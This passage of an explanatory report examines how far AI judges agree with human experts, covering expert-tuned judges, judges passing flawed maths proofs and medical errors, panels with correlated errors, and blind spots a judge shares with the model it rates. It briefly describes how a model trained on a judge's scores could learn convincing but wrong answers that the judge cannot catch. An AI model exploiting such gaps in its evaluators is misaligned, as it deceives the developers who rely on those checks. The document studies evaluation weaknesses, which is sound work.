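Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals judged answers and explained their reasoning, which the researchers turned into written standards. Other specialists then applied the standards independently, and the researchers clarified the wording where the specialists disagreed. Once the standards were final, an AI coding agent proposed changes to the AI judge's instructions wherever the judge's verdicts differed most from the experts' labels, which stayed fixed.

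The researchers tested the finished judges on new examples. At least two specialists labelled each one, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The last column gives F1, which combines how often a judge's labels are correct with how many of the experts' labels it reproduces. A perfect score is 1.

| What the judge decides | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's match with the final labels (F1) |
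|---|---|---|
| What type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.39 | 0.75 |

The two columns use different scales, so the judge didn't necessarily do better than the experts where its number is higher. But both numbers are lowest for checking claims, the task that depends most on finding out what is true.

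Even the 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. The test was designed so that about 80% of the claims were supported, so a judge that called every claim supported would have scored about 0.71. It would also have agreed with the experts on more claims than the actual judge did (80% against 74%), but it would have caught no unsupported ones. Wilde and colleagues also report an average that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. On that measure, their judge scored 0.69, compared with about 0.44 for one that called every claim supported.

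The judge was sometimes right when the experts weren't. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of cases, the judge was right or the claim was at least open to doubt. For example, an answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. But this review covered only claims the judge had rejected, so it couldn't find false claims that both the judge and the experts had accepted.

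*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* also compared the tuned source judge with two judges that AI coding agents had designed without expert guidance. The tuned judge's agreement with experts on which sources were bad (measured by kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. The comparison favours the tuned judge because the agents never saw the experts' standards or labels. They had to guess, for instance, that "bad" included commercial content and informal sources. Giving an untuned model the written standards would have been a fairer test of whether tuning helps.

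Everyone who wrote either paper works at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind, so they have an interest in the method's success. The company keeps its test questions and full procedures for judging neutrality private, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

Experts can use this method to apply their standards to far more answers than they could read. Once they define what makes an outlet state-controlled, a model can apply that definition thousands of times. But they can't write down every fact in their field, and the developer needs a new panel and new standards for each field.

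### When AI judges pass wrong answers

AI judges do well when the answer is in the text they are given. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 judges picked out the diagnoses in a response and decided whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. Each judge had an F1 score of at least 0.97 when a clinician checked its work. These tasks required careful reading but little medical judgement.

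AI judges did much worse on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, each in their own area, and seven AI judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
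| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' only because its two kinds of mistake partly cancel. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 flawed ones and reject about 83 sound ones. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

The errors also depended on the area of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4's averaged 0.15 lower, apparently because some judges give lower scores to proofs that skip routine steps, while experts accept them. A model trained on these scores could learn to write convincing but wrong proofs in combinatorics and needlessly long ones in complex analysis.

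Stricter instructions didn't bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores closer to the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.69 with the original instructions and 0.67 with the stricter ones. But the experts hadn't graded by the stricter instructions, so there was little reason to expect agreement to improve. The leading models of late 2026 would probably catch more of the flaws. For proofs written in a formal language, a proof checker is a better judge than a person or a model.

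*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 AI outputs on rare diseases that experts had marked as failures, and gave four AI judges the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini still passed 47.9% of the failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained specifically for medicine, passed all 138 it managed to score. The judges gave full marks to one output whose reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the stomach's outlet but whose final answer placed the blockage in the first part of the intestine.

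Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the judges had the correct diagnosis. They seem to have given too much weight to fluent reasoning. All four were small or older models, and stronger ones might do better. The test also contained only failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

An AI judge that agrees with human experts in one language may not do so in another. In *HealMed* (2026), an AI judge's scores on a five-point scale were within one point of experts' scores for 95.6% of medical answers in Thai but only 64.4% in Japanese. The comparison used only 45 answers per language. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), an AI judge gave GPT-5-Mini's medical answers in Bangla an average of 80.2%, while human assessors gave them 57.6%.

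### How many votes does a panel of AI judges have?

Using several judges might reduce these errors if the judges make different mistakes. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with answers to medical questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five AI judges and six clinicians rated the answers on 11 criteria. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale.

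The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on four criteria. The best panel matched them on five, but the researchers had to use the clinicians' ratings to weight the judges. A panel with equal weights matched them on only one.

A match meant similar scores across many answers, but judges could still disagree on individual ones. On individual answers, the average kappa was 0.53 between two AI judges, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician. So the AI judges shared tendencies that the clinicians did not. For example, each AI judge found demographic bias in almost no answers, while the clinicians sometimes found it. If every judge gives the same wrong score, weighting the judges differently cannot correct it.

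The clinicians weren't a perfect standard, since they also disagreed with one another and tended to favour answers written by clinicians. The AI judges may all have been right on some answers, but we can't tell which ones from their agreement alone.

The effect of shared errors on a panel is easy to calculate. Suppose each judge's score is the true score plus an error, all the judges' errors vary by the same amount, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging k judges then reduces random variation as much as averaging

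k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. Adding more can never bring the total above 1/ρ, which here is two. If the judges make completely different errors, ρ is zero and five judges count as five. (The kappas above can't simply replace ρ, because judges also agree when they are all correct.)

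This formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer, not biases that the judges share. Williams and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude favoured longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians did, while GPT-5 favoured them about as much as the clinicians.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) studies another limit, the number of human labels needed to learn how to combine the judges' verdicts. Seven judges giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce 128 combinations. A developer could estimate the right answer for each combination separately, but most combinations would need several human-labelled examples. The alternative is to learn a single weight for each judge, which requires far fewer labels but can't capture cases where the meaning of one judge's vote depends on the others' votes.

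In tests on four real datasets, the simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were statistically clear. In simulated data where the right answer depended on six judges' verdicts together, the full table of combinations became much more accurate once there were enough labels. But a developer with few specialists is unlikely to have that many labels.

Judges with different information are more useful than extra judges with the same information. For the heart-drug question, a developer might combine a model, a drug database and a cardiologist, even though that gives only three votes.

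### Can a judge see past its own blind spots?

An AI judge may be as shallow as the model it rates. If both learned from the same outdated web pages that a drug is safe for people with kidney disease, the model will recommend it to these patients and the judge will approve the recommendation.

Suppose a model gets 200 out of 1,000 medical answers wrong. Half of the errors are careless mistakes, and an AI judge catches 70% of them. The other half come from gaps in knowledge that the judge shares, and it catches only 10% of those. The judge finds 80 errors and misses 120, of which 90 come from the shared gaps. Now suppose training removes every error the judge can catch and changes nothing else. The judge would find no errors, but 120 answers would still be wrong. The developer would need a specialist or another outside source to discover this.

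The mathematics results fit this explanation. Some of the judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where several of the models also wrote their worst proofs. For example, experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues also cite Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that AI judges fail on problems they can't solve themselves. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes judges that confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones when checking diagnosis codes. This made the models look better than they were.

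Using a judge from another company may not make up for missing expertise. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for judges to favour models from their own family after accounting for the quality of the proofs. Williams and colleagues found a clear preference in Gemini and a smaller one in GPT-5, but not in every judge. Two models from different companies can still lack the same specialist knowledge, especially if few people have written it down.

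### Is checking easier than answering?

A judge doesn't always need to know more than the model, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm that they are the factors of a large number is much easier than finding them. Tools let a judge check more answers. The judge can run a program's tests, look up a dose in a drug database, or open a cited page to see whether it supports the claim.

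Among these studies, Jain and colleagues' comes closest to testing this idea. Their AI rater, a Gemini model with web search, checked sentences from Google's own chatbot and was more accurate than the majority judgment of the human raters. Search can supply facts that the chatbot didn't know or use, so a model with search may catch errors that it would have made itself. However, the researchers didn't test the same rater without search, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy came from searching.

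Tools work best when someone has recorded the right answer and the judge knows to look for it. For example, a search can confirm the maximum dose of a drug. But participants in the GPQA study had web access and still got most of the hard questions outside their field wrong. The judges in *CLExEval* didn't need to search for the correct diagnosis, and they still passed many wrong answers.

Omissions remain the hardest errors to catch. An AI judge with a calculator could work out that Anna might lose her tax exclusion by selling her condo in September 2027, but only if it checked that date unprompted or a tax specialist's rubric included the check.
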